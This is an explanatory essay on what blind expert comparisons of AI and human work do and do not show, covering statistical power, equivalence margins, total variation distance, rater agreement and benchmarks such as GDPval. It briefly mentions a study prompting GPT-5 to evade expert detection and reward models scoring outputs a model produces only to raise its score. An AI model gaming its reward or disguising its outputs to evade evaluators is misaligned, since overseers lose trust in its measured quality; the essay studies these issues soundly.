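# What follows when experts cannot tell AI outputs from human expert outputs

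## What it means that experts cannot tell the difference

Researchers often use blind comparisons to test how well an AI model does expert work. They mix texts, designs or diagnoses from the model with ones from human experts, hide which is which, and ask other experts to judge them. In many of these studies, the judges cannot tell which items came from the model, or they rate the two kinds as equally good. People then draw one of three conclusions, each much broader than the questions the judges answered: that the model has an expert's ability, that expert judgments are a sound basis for training models, or that the model can take over the expert's work.

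A typical example is a Swedish study of psychological advice, *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took six questions and their printed answers from a column in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, where psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists advise readers on relationships and mental health. They had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which could draw on twenty other columns, write a second answer to each question, and they edited out giveaways such as bullet points. Forty-three licensed clinicians, forty of them psychologists, each read at least two of the questions with both unlabelled answers. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 for scientific quality and for three kinds of empathy, said whether an AI or an expert had written it, and chose the answer they preferred.

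The clinicians identified the right author 45% of the time, no better than chance, and preferred the chatbot's answers overall. They rated the chatbot 3.46 for scientific quality and the experts 3.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. The researchers had planned for at least 64 raters but stopped early for lack of time and money. The chatbot scored clearly higher on emotional and motivational empathy. No clinician asked the chatbot a question, and the study has no data on what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

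The design goes back to a game that Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question whether machines can think with one that could be tested. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, so that their voices can't identify them, and must then say which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing guessed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Present-day studies still hide the source and count correct identifications, but in most of them raters read finished work instead of asking questions. Philosophers still dispute what passing would show about thinking.

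### Three findings under one word

The Swedish clinicians did three different jobs, and a good result on any of them can end up in a headline as "indistinguishable".

In an identification test, raters (the people who judge, here usually experts) say whether an item came from a human or a model. If they do no better than chance, the finding is indistinguishability in the strict sense. The test requires blinding, which means that the raters do not know the source and the researchers have removed formatting or other marks that would reveal it. The chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, and it is not always one half. In *The Perfection Paradox*, Ahmad, Macvean and colleagues (2026) showed sixteen software experts three designs for an API, the interface through which programs exchange requests. A model had produced one of the designs and human engineers the other two. Three experts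 picked out the model's design, which the paper reports as significantly below chance. That would be correct if the chance level were one half, but with one AI design among three it is one third, or about five in sixteen. Sixteen people guessing would get three or fewer right about one time in six.

Most of these tests are forced choices, so raters must pick an answer even if they have no idea. When they guess between two options, they are right about half the time. In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 32 clinicians five pairs of rare-disease case reports, with one report in every pair from their AI system and one from a medical journal. Twenty-six of the clinicians identified the AI report in at most three of the five pairs. Someone guessing at random has a 26/32 chance of getting three or fewer right, so guessing would produce this result on average.

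In a quality comparison, raters say which of two outputs is better. If they prefer the model's about as often as the expert's, the finding is parity. The same opinions can produce very different figures depending on how ties are handled. Suppose that in 100 pairs raters prefer the model's work 20 times, prefer the expert's 30 times and call the rest a tie. The model then wins 20% of all pairs, is "as good or better" in 70%, and wins 40% of the pairs that had a winner. If the raters had been forced to choose and had split the ties evenly, the model would have won 45% of all pairs.

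The third finding is that AI and human outputs receive equal scores. Raters mark each output on a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and the researchers compare averages. "Equal" often means only that the difference was not statistically significant, which is also the result when a study is too small to detect a difference. *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements*, a small pilot on applications for specialist medical training, found no significant difference in readability, originality or persuasiveness. It then cites a similar null result from emergency medicine as a sign that AI statements "can achieve parity".

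Each of the three findings can hold while the other two fail. In a hypothetical hospital study, a doctor and a model each write one letter to the patient about each of 100 test results, and raters see the two letters together. For simplicity, every letter by the doctor scores 4 out of 5.

| | Raters pick out the model's letter | Raters prefer the model's letter | Average score, model against doctor |
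|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 3 against 4 |
| Model B | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 3 against 4 |
| Model C | 100 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 4 against 4 |

Model A opens every letter with the same courteous sentence, so everyone recognises it. Half its letters are excellent and earn 5, and the other half are useless and earn 1, so it achieves only parity. Model B's letters are always a little worse than the doctor's and earn 3. Raters notice this, but half attribute the weaker letter to a machine and half to an overworked doctor, so they identify Model B no better than chance, and none of them prefers its letters. Model C has the same recognisable opening as Model A, but three-quarters of its letters earn 5 and the rest earn 1. Its average score equals the doctor's and raters usually prefer its letters, but a quarter of its patients get a useless one.

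In one study, experts could usually tell AI proposals from human ones but rated the two about equally on average. For *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had researchers and three mid-2025 models write one-page plans for the same eight projects, which produced 8 human and 24 AI proposals. Four senior physicists and astronomers recognised 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. (The two rates are given separately because a reviewer who answered "AI" every time would have been right about three quarters of the proposals.) They gave the AI proposals an average of 3.51 out of 5 and the human ones 3.52. Results varied by project. The human proposal scored higher in five of the eight, and the AI proposals had their largest leads where the human plan was weak.

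People can prefer AI answers even when they can tell them from human ones. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) paired AI answers with human answers from the websites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and asked 100 non-expert annotators which looked more human-written and which they would rather endorse. The annotators judged the AI answer more human-written in 6.7% of the pairs but preferred to endorse it in 60.4%.

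Experts' judgments of who wrote a text and how good it is can also influence each other. When the Swedish clinicians believed an answer was the expert's, they preferred it about 94% of the time, whoever had written it. They may have preferred it because they thought an expert wrote it, or the preference may have come first. Franke Föyen and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, a bias in favour of experts, but they asked both questions about the same texts, so the answers alone cannot settle which judgment came first.

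All three findings depend on who the raters are. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares 28 readers who had graduate training in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers favoured the human excerpts for writing quality by a factor of about eight, while the general readers favoured the AI's. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, sorted all 32 proposals correctly, so the texts did differ in ways that the human reviewers only partly detected.

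Whether experts can tell the difference also depends on the sample they see. Any source, human or model, has an output distribution, which is the probability that it produces each possible output, including those that turn up once in ten thousand tries. Raters see only a few outputs drawn from it. Statisticians use a measure called total variation distance to describe how far two such distributions can differ without a panel noticing.

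### How common the finding is

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) is the widest recent systematic review of studies in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. It covers 30 studies of text, images and voices published in 2025 and 2026, with raters ranging from children to spine surgeons. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%. In 17 studies the researchers doubted that people could beat chance, in six they concluded that people could, and in seven they took no clear side. Average accuracy, weighted by panel size, was 58% for texts that usually serve as evidence of their author's competence, such as application statements and academic manuscripts.

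Both ends of the range come from small panels. The 100% comes from two expert poets who both identified an AI-generated poem, and the 28% from twenty language instructors who judged translations into Arabic. Small panels are normal when the raters are specialists, and seven of the thirty studies had fewer than ten raters. Ramos searched only one database, Scopus, and screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 hits, so he may well have missed some studies. Many of the models are now old, including the GPT-4 that generated the Swedish advice.

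Detection rates vary widely with the circumstances. In one study in the review, people identified an unseen chat partner 52% of the time without warning, and 85% of the time when the researchers had told them beforehand that it might be an AI. In another, people detected 64% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from one image generator.

Two studies of application essays found very different results on what looks like the same task. Vaccaro, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Personal Statement*, took medical school essays from 2019, before chatbots, and had ChatGPT write new ones from summaries of them. Across 325 scoring sheets, seventeen admissions readers correctly judged whether a person or ChatGPT had written the essay 56% of the time. They scored the AI essays higher, at 5.02 against 4.67 on a seven-point scale. Goodman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Machine?*,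 mixed 50 statements from applicants to a physical therapy programme with 50 written by Google's Gemini. Their two raters were right 97% and 99% of the time.

The gap may be partly because the generators differed and the ChatGPT essays drew on real applicants' stories. The raters may have differed more. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on suspicion in book reviews, sums up earlier experiments in which thousands of people scored 50–52%. It also describes one in which annotators who used language models daily for their own writing recognised AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. Two raters could easily both be frequent users like these. Two are too few to represent admissions readers in general, and seventeen is also a small sample.

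To deal with this, Ramos bases the margin of error on the number of raters. Oddly, two people who were almost never wrong about a hundred essays then do not count as reliably above chance. For the seventeen admissions readers, the same method gives a range of roughly 34% to 76%. Treating every scoring sheet as an independent judgment would give about 51% to 61%, with the lower end just above chance. The correct range is somewhere between these, because one reader's twenty judgments are related but give more information than a single observation.

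A later citation states the result more strongly than the original paper did. Vaccaro and colleagues described the AI essays as "nearly indistinguishable" from human ones, based on a figure of 56%. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, a later study of real applicants, cites the same experiment as showing that readers were "unable to distinguish" the AI essays from the human ones.

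### Three inferences

From here people reason onward, usually in a sentence or two at the end of a paper. Liu and colleagues put their equal scores under the heading of capability, though they limit the claim to short, structured proposals. Written out in full, and without that limit, the capability argument goes like this:

1. In a blind test, expert raters cannot tell the model's outputs from human experts' outputs, or they judge the two equally good.
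2. Outputs that pass such a test are as good as the experts' outputs.
3. Whatever produces outputs as good as an expert's has the ability that the expert used to produce them.

Therefore the model has expert capability in that field.

The reward argument concerns training. A reward model learns from human judgments to score outputs, and developers then train another model to produce outputs that earn high scores. If experts rate a model's work as highly as their colleagues' work, their ratings look like a sensible thing to train on. Chu and colleagues come close to this step: they checked AI judges against five clinicians before using such judges to compare systems, and their training method has a place where a judge's score can go in. The argument runs:

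1. Expert raters judge the model's outputs to be as good as human experts' outputs.
2. What experts judge equally good is equally good.
3. A reward model that learns from these judgments will also score correctly the outputs that no expert has seen, including those that a model produces because they raise its score.

Therefore expert judgments can serve as the model's training reward.

The deployment argument is the one with the most immediate consequences. Ahmad and colleagues took their experts' failure to spot the AI design as "suggesting production-ready quality for established patterns". To get from there to a model that does the work in the expert's place takes four premises:

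1. In a blind test on a sample of cases, expert raters cannot tell the model's outputs from human experts' outputs, or they judge the two equally good.
2. The sample resembles the cases that the model will meet in use.
3. A model that matches the expert on such a sample will fail no more often than the expert in use, and its failures will do no more harm.
4. If that is so, an organisation may put the model in the expert's place.

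Therefore the model can be deployed in place of the expert.

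## Not told apart is not the same as identical

The capability, reward and deployment arguments all start from a panel that found no difference, but small panels can easily miss a real difference. If ten experts each judge one text, and each has a 75% chance of naming its source correctly, a standard statistical test will fail to detect their ability about three times in four.

The test starts from the assumption that the raters are guessing, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. It produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from chance if everyone guessed. When the p-value is below 5%, researchers by convention reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the raters can tell the difference. A higher p-value, called non-significant, does not show that they can't. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis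 is true, so it cannot also be evidence for it. The paper cites an estimate that about half of scientific papers mistakenly report a non-significant result as if it showed no effect.

The mistake also rewards weak studies. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) looked at projects that counted a finding of "no effect" as replicated when both the original and the new study were non-significant. They point out that researchers can nearly always meet this standard by using small enough samples. A company could likewise use a small sample to claim that experts can't tell its model's outputs from a human's.

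### How many judgments a test needs

If raters have a true accuracy of 50% plus δ, the number of independent judgments needed to detect it is roughly

n ≈ 1.96/δ²

"Detect" here means having an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, a common target in study planning. The formula follows from the standard error of the observed accuracy (the typical size of its random error), which is 0.5/√n for n judgments when accuracy is near 50%. A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from chance, and to get one 80% of the time, the true accuracy must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that. Setting δ equal to the total of 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives 1.96/δ², where 1.96 is 2.80²/4 and matches the significance threshold only by coincidence.

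| True accuracy | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 72% | 40 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many judgments. Thirty-two clinicians each judged five pairs of rare-disease reports, and those 160 judgments were enough to distinguish an accuracy of about 61% from chance. In the experiment with medical school essays, which had 325 scoring sheets, readers were 56% accurate. If that were their true accuracy, an experiment of that size would fail to distinguish it from chance about four times in ten. These calculations are optimistic because they treat every judgment as independent.

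The wording of a result seldom reflects this. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 over the real person 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. UC San Diego's announcement, *AI can seem more human than real humans*, calls the model "statistically indistinguishable" from the people it was compared with. It takes about 540 judgments to distinguish a true rate of 56% from chance, so a smaller experiment may find a model "statistically indistinguishable" from people mainly because it had too few conversations to detect a difference.

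### How drug regulators test for sameness

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because a company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug must show that the copy works like the original. If finding no significant difference were enough, the easiest way to win approval would be to run a tiny, careless trial. Regulators therefore assume that the two products differ, and the company must provide data good enough to reject that assumption.

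*Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* describes a typical study, in which 18 to 60 healthy volunteers take the original drug and its copy at different times, half of them starting with the copy. The company measures how much of the drug reaches the blood and compares the averages. Under 2024 guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, it must calculate a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of copy to original, which is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. The whole interval must lie between 80% and 125%. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a ratio below 80% and the other a ratio above 125%. A study that is too small or too noisy fails because its interval is too wide. The company must also fix its statistical model before it has the results.

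The limits, 80% and 125%, form what statisticians call an equivalence margin, the largest difference that everyone has agreed in advance to ignore. For a panel, researchers might decide that any accuracy between 45% and 55% is close enough to guessing. Suppose the raters then get 52% right:

- With 100 judgments, the 90% interval runs from about 44% to 60%. The difference from chance is not significant, but the study has not shown equivalence either.
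- With 2,000 judgments, the interval runs from about 50.2% to 53.8%. The difference is still not significant at the usual level, and this time the study has shown equivalence.
- With 5,000 judgments, the interval runs from about 50.8% to 53.2%. The raters can tell the sources apart slightly better than chance, and their accuracy is also within the margin.

If raters are only guessing, a study with a margin of five percentage points needs about 860 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Few expert panels make close to that many judgments.

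Researchers can also calculate how strongly the data favour guessing over a particular level of skill. A score of 20 out of 40 is only 2.3 times as likely if raters are guessing as it is if their true accuracy is 60%, while a score of 100 out of 200 is about 59 times as likely. Halsey quotes a rule of thumb that a ratio of 8 is moderately strong evidence and 32 is strong.

It is harder to say where the margin should be. For drugs, it depends on what a difference would do to the patient. Schall and Endrenyi (2010), in *Bioequivalence*, mention a European guideline that narrows the range to 90–111% for drugs where the gap between a useful and a harmful dose is small. They also say the whole method assumes that two products with similar blood levels will have similar effects. Searches over two decades had found essentially no cases of approved generics failing in patients because this assumption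 was wrong. Identification accuracy has no similar record, and nobody has shown that a model is safe to use when experts recognise its work 54% of the time but unsafe at 58%.

### How far apart two sources can be

Even a very large panel only measures what its raters notice. To describe the actual difference between two sources, statisticians compare their output distributions. Write M(x) for the probability that the model produces output x and H(x) for the probability that the human expert does. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences over all outputs, ignoring their signs:

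TV = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if the sources never produce the same output.

This number sets a ceiling on the accuracy of any rater, however skilled. Suppose a fair coin decides which source produces the output, and a rater answers "model" for every output in some set A and "human" for the rest. The rater is right with probability M(A) when the source is the model, and with probability 1 − H(A) when it is the human. On average this gives

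accuracy = ½ M(A) + ½ (1 − H(A)) = ½ + ½ (M(A) − H(A))

The best choice for A is the set of outputs that the model produces more often than the human. Both distributions add up to 1, so the model's excess probability on those outputs equals its shortfall on the others. Each is half of the sum above, so M(A) − H(A) equals TV. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½(1 + TV). Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reach the same limit in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* using Le Cam's lemma, a classical result that a detector's two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV.

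Suppose a doctor's letters to patients are short 50% of the time, medium 30% and long 20%, while a model's are short 30% of the time, medium 30% and long 40%. If the letters differ in nothing else, TV is ½(0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. A rater does best by attributing long letters to the model and short ones to the doctor, and guessing on the rest, which is right 60% of the time.

(These formulas are for raters who see one output at a time. If they see one from each source side by side they have more to go on, and the ceiling rises to at most ½ + TV − ½TV².)

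A panel can prove that two sources differ but not that they are the same, because its accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV. Rearranging the formula shows that TV is at least twice the observed accuracy, minus 1. If raters are right 60% of the time, and the sample is large enough to trust that figure, TV is at least 0.2. If they are right 50% of the time, TV is at least 0, which is true of any two sources.

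Accuracy far below 50% also shows that the outputs differ. Jones and Bergen found that people picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time, which news reports treated as the clearest pass of all. If those people's answers had been reversed, they would have been right 73% of the time, so GPT-4.5's messages were reliably different from the real people's.

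Some differences are almost impossible to see in a single output. In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) give the example of a model that always produces the same good sentence, which a rater who sees it once has no reason to suspect. To catch such cases, they combined human ratings with the probability that the model gave to each sentence. They tested this on news headlines from a model set to prefer its most likely words, which makes its output safer and more repetitive. Crowdworkers' ratings alone separated these headlines from human ones with about 54% accuracy. Adding the model's probabilities raised accuracy to 87% and the lower bound on TV from 0.08 to 0.74. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that a test based on limited information can reveal a poor model but "cannot certify that it is good". Models have improved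 a lot since 2019, but a reader who sees one headline still can't tell how many others are just like it.

Small differences also become easier to detect as outputs accumulate. If the total variation distance between the model's outputs and the human's is 0.1, nobody can identify the source of a single output more than 55% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues show that for sets of independent outputs from the same source, this distance approaches 1 as the sets get larger, unless the two distributions are identical. For example, if a feature appears in 55% of the model's outputs and 45% of the human's, counting it in 100 outputs identifies the source about 84% of the time, and in 400 outputs about 98%. A hospital or school that adopts a model will soon have thousands of its outputs.

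### An experiment with game theory problems

One study measured both how AI outputs differed from human ones and what people noticed. For *Human or Machine? Assessing AI's Ability to Generate Game-Theory Questions*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) collected exam and homework problems from instructors of undergraduate game theory at five leading American universities. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 write problems for the same kind of course, using either a short prompt or a 277-line one. In the long prompt, they warned the model that an expert would try to pick out the AI-written problems and told it to avoid detection.

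The researchers wanted to compare substance, not style, so they had a second model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, rewrite every problem in the same voice. Gemini also wrote all the solutions, including those to the human problems. The final collection had 90 human problems, 90 from the short prompt and 90 from the long one. Sixty-seven raters each judged 40 problems, about half of them human, and earned 50 cents for every correct answer. Only some raters saw the solutions.

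The 67 raters averaged 50.9% accuracy. The best scored 70% and the worst 30%, about the range expected if all 67 had flipped coins. Each rater made only 40 judgments, enough to reliably detect an individual's skill only if their accuracy was about 72% or higher. The group average is more precise, with a 90% interval of about 49% to 53%, based on the spread between raters. If the researchers had set an equivalence margin of five points in advance, the group's accuracy would have counted as equivalent to guessing.

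Golub and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the raters could tell the difference collectively. They pooled all 2,680 judgments, shuffled the labels "human" and "GPT-5" among the problems thousands of times, and counted how often the shuffled labels matched the raters' answers as well as the true ones did. This happened less than 2% of the time, for a p-value of 0.014. When they kept only the judgments that raters had made with medium or high confidence and with the solutions in view, accuracy was 53.4% and the p-value was 0.0006. (The paper's conclusion gives 0.012 for what appears to be the same test.)

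The pooled test probably contains an error. If half of the shuffled labels are "human", they must match the raters' answers 50% of the time on average, whatever the raters said. In the paper, they match 48.8% of the time. Shuffling labels across all 450 versions of the problems in the study, counting those with and without solutions separately, would give that figure, because only 180 of those versions (40%) are human. The raters answered "human" about 56% of the time, so labels that are 40% human would match their answers only 48.8% of the time (0.56 × 0.4 + 0.44 × 0.6 = 0.488). This makes the raters' ordinary performance look better than chance.

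This would also explain an odd pattern in the results. For raters who saw solutions, the p-value was 0.105 with the long prompt and 0.488 with the short one, but 0.002 when the researchers combined the two groups. None of the tests with equal numbers of human and GPT-5 problems gave a significant result. A test against 50% that treats the judgments as independent gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the overall accuracy of 50.9% and about 0.02 for the 53.4%. But the 53.4% comes from only one of twelve combinations of prompt, solutions and confidence in the paper, and one such result in twelve tests is not surprising.

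The researchers anticipated the objection that their contrast between individuals and the group is only a matter of sample size. They reply that the result became stronger when they dropped the low-confidence judgments, although the sample shrank, and that a sample of similar size without solutions showed nothing. The reply is sound in principle. Dropping pure guesses raises δ, and the number of judgments needed falls with its square. But the evidence for it is thin:

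- High-confidence judgments were no more accurate than low-confidence ones. What improvement there was came from the medium-confidence group.
- Confident raters who did not see solutions were right 50.0% of the time. The gap between that and 53.4% has a margin of error of about five points, so the solutions may have made no difference.
- The paper describes the sample without solutions as the larger one, at 1,920 judgments, but 1,000 of those came from raters who did see solutions.

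The stronger evidence of a difference comes from a simple statistical classifier. The researchers gave it nine measurable features, such as the number of words, equations and sub-questions, and tested it on problems not used in training. It separated human problems from short-prompt ones with 66.7% accuracy and from long-prompt ones with 70.0%. The table gives the lower bounds on TV that these accuracies imply.

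| Who or what judged | Accuracy | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 50.9% | 0.02 |
| Raters with solutions, replacing unsure answers with coin flips | 51.8% | 0.04 |
| Classifier, short prompt | 66.7% | 0.33 |
| Classifier, long prompt | 70.0% | 0.40 |

(The second row counts all the judgments made with solutions, because the 53.4% applies only to about half of them. Taken alone, it would give 0.07.)

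With 180 problems in each comparison, the true accuracy for the long prompt could be as low as about 63%, which would still put TV at about 0.27. The original problems probably differed even more, since rewriting them all in the same way can hide differences but not create them. The raters therefore missed almost all of a substantial difference.

The most consistent clue was the length of the solution divided by the length of the problem. This ratio averaged 2.27 for human problems, 1.96 for GPT-5 problems written with the short prompt and 1.66 for those written with the long one, so the instructions to avoid detection seem to have backfired. Golub and colleagues read this as a sign that human instructors ask for more reasoning per word of setup. It could equally mean that GPT-5 writes wordier problems, since its problems were longer than the human ones while solutions in all three groups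 averaged around 300 words. The researchers warn that better prompts could easily remove clues like this, and that a difference is not necessarily a flaw.

The paper calls its raters experts, but they were 35 doctoral students in economics and 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in game theory. The doctoral students did slightly worse, at 49.9% against 52.0%, so there is no sign that more training would have helped. But neither group consisted of professors who write such problems. The raters also spent a median of 30 seconds on each problem, although the long prompt asked for problems that could take up to 40 minutes to solve. A professor who worked through each problem might notice much more.

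### Indistinguishable to whom?

Cryptographers have a stricter notion of indistinguishability, which always specifies who is trying to tell the difference. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of secure encryption that researchers now usually describe as a game. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and has to guess which. The encryption is secure if no efficient program can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. A program counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the secret key.

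The two sets of encrypted messages can still be completely different. In Goldwasser and Micali's own system, no encrypted message can stand for both 0 and 1, because the recipient could not decode it. The total variation distance is therefore 1, and an attacker with unlimited time could always tell the two sets apart. The system is secure only because telling them apart seems to require solving a problem about large numbers that is very hard for anyone who, unlike the recipient, doesn't know their prime factors. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, but if it is, the guarantee covers every efficient program, including those that no one has written yet.

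In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to programs that predict, for example, a patient's chance of surviving five years. They imagine a medical board that receives patient files, each with an outcome, and has to say whether the outcomes really happened or were drawn at random from the program's predictions. The program passes if, for every test in a stated class, the rates of positive answers in the two cases differ by at most a small number ε.

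A program can pass and still be wrong about everyone. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient test can distinguish the two groups from their files. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival then passes, although each patient's true chance is either 0 or 100%. Dwork and colleagues accept this consequence and write that it is possible to learn an incorrect model "that cannot be detected by efficient inspection".

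Dwork and colleagues also show that the meaning of a pass depends on what the board may look at. The board might see only files and outcomes, see the predictions as well, run the program on any patient it likes, or even read the code. Under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, a program must in some cases be far more complex to pass once the board can run it on patients it chooses. They argue from this that auditors should be able to query a program and not only see its past predictions. Raters who read finished texts have even less access than that.

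It is hard to say what class of tests a panel of experts represents. The raters in the game theory study were 67 students at one university, who spent half a minute on each problem, had no labelled examples and got no feedback during the task. The result covers only the tests those students applied, so it might not hold even for the same students if someone told them to compare the lengths of problems and solutions. A cryptographic guarantee would still hold after such advice, because it already covers every efficient way of using it.

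Better judges can also appear without anyone training the panel, like the two newer AI models that sorted every research proposal correctly. So when a panel finds two sources indistinguishable, that finding applies to those judges at that time.

### When an undetected difference does not matter

One could object that a difference no relevant judge can detect may not matter, since TV does not measure importance. If a model ended every letter with two spaces instead of one, and a doctor never did, the TV between them would be 1, but no patient would be worse off.

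A difference that raters can't detect doesn't matter when the output is meant to affect people like them and they judge it as those people would use it. If readers enjoy a model's short stories as much as a novelist's and can't tell which is which, a statistical difference in sentence length doesn't make the stories any less enjoyable. The same goes for a thank-you note or background music. But the raters need to see as much of the output as a user would, because someone who reads fifty stories by the same model may get tired of a plot that seemed fresh the first time.

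It is wrong when the value of the output depends on something the raters do not observe. Schall and Endrenyi recount, for example, that in the early 1970s doctors reported poisonings with digoxin, a heart drug. One British manufacturer had changed its production process, which unintentionally made its tablets release more of the drug into the blood. The tablets still contained the same dose of the same drug, so a panel of cardiologists looking at them could not have told old from new, and the difference became apparent only in patients.

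The game theory problems could belong in either category. For a professor who needs one exam question, it hardly matters that a classifier could guess where it came from. But students whose professors all use GPT-5 would work through a different mix of problems than earlier students did, even if each problem looked normal. Golub and colleagues did not measure what anyone learned from the problems, so it is unknown whether those students would be worse off.

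## When experts disagree with one another

Researchers can check whether an expert correctly identified a text as human or AI, but if one expert prefers a model's letter and another prefers a doctor's, there is usually no answer key to show who is right. Such disagreements are common. When Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare AI and human work for *GDPval*, two experts who judged the same pair agreed only about 71% of the time.

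### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even if the raters' judgments have almost nothing in common. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 letters and decide whether each is fit to send:

| | Doctor B: send | Doctor B: don't send | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: send | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Doctor A: don't send | 8 | 2 | 10 |
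| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 letters. But each doctor approves 90% of them, so if both had picked their letters at random, they would still have approved about 81 of the same letters and rejected one, for an agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters use:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

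Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. If each doctor had approved half the letters and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would have been 0.68. The table shows 18 letters that at least one doctor rejected, and both doctors rejected only two of them. Raw agreement is still high because most letters are easy to approve.

Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, then subtracting the result from 1. The doctors disagree on 16% of the letters, while two verdicts drawn at random from all 200 would differ 18.1% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.16/0.181, or about 0.12. Alpha works for any number of raters, even if some skip items. It can also count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

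All these statistics measure reliability, which is whether another rater would have given the same judgment. They don't measure validity, which is whether the judgments measure what they are supposed to measure. For example, two doctors who approve every polite letter will agree perfectly, even if one of the letters gives the wrong dose.

### Three ways to reach 50%

If a large panel compares a model's letters with a doctor's and prefers the model's in half of all judgments, the letters may be equally good and the raters may be choosing arbitrarily. The doctor's letters could also be better every time, but the raters can't see why and guess. Or half the raters may always prefer the model's short letters, while the other half always prefer the doctor's long ones.

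| Why the rate is 50% | Two raters agree on a pair | A rater repeats their choice on a second look |
|---|---|---|
| The letters are equally good | 50% | 50% |
| The doctor's are better, but raters guess | 50% | 50% |
| Raters belong to two firm camps | 50% | 100% |

Agreement between raters is the same in all three cases. Researchers can detect the camps by repeating some pairs or by checking whether individual raters lean strongly one way. But no amount of rating by this panel will distinguish equal letters from letters whose difference the panel can't see. Doing so requires outside information, such as a check of the doses or a record of what patients did next.

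(Experts can also agree completely and still produce a rate of 50%, as with the hypothetical Model A, whose letters were half excellent and half useless.)

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the data, such as which camp a rater belongs to. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard ways of training on preferences combine the raters' judgments by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often voters place it above the others, regardless of how much the choice matters to them. If 60 patients slightly prefer a letter without a warning and 40 badly need the warning, the letter without it wins.

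Real raters do sometimes split into opposed groups. In the study of AI fiction mentioned earlier, readers with graduate training in writing strongly favoured the human excerpts, while general readers favoured the AI's. A panel with the right mix of the two groups would have rated the excerpts equal overall, even though neither group thought they were.

### GDPval

GDPval is OpenAI's attempt to measure how well models do paid work, using self-contained tasks. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers. These are the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product made by a human. In one task,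 a golf club concierge has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a printable guide to managing reservations.

The scores come from 220 of these tasks, which OpenAI has released openly. Half of them take five hours or more by the professionals' estimates. For each comparison, an expert in the same occupation read the request and the files, ranked unlabelled products from the human and the model, and wrote down the reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. These comparisons are not independent because there are nine for each task, and the margin of error is between two and seven percentage points, depending on how much the results vary between tasks.

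Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding was imperfect. They removed model names from the files but did not change style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. If experts recognised a model's work, their opinion of AI could have affected their choice in either direction. The headline results measure which work the experts preferred, so they are evidence about parity, not about whether experts could tell the outputs apart.

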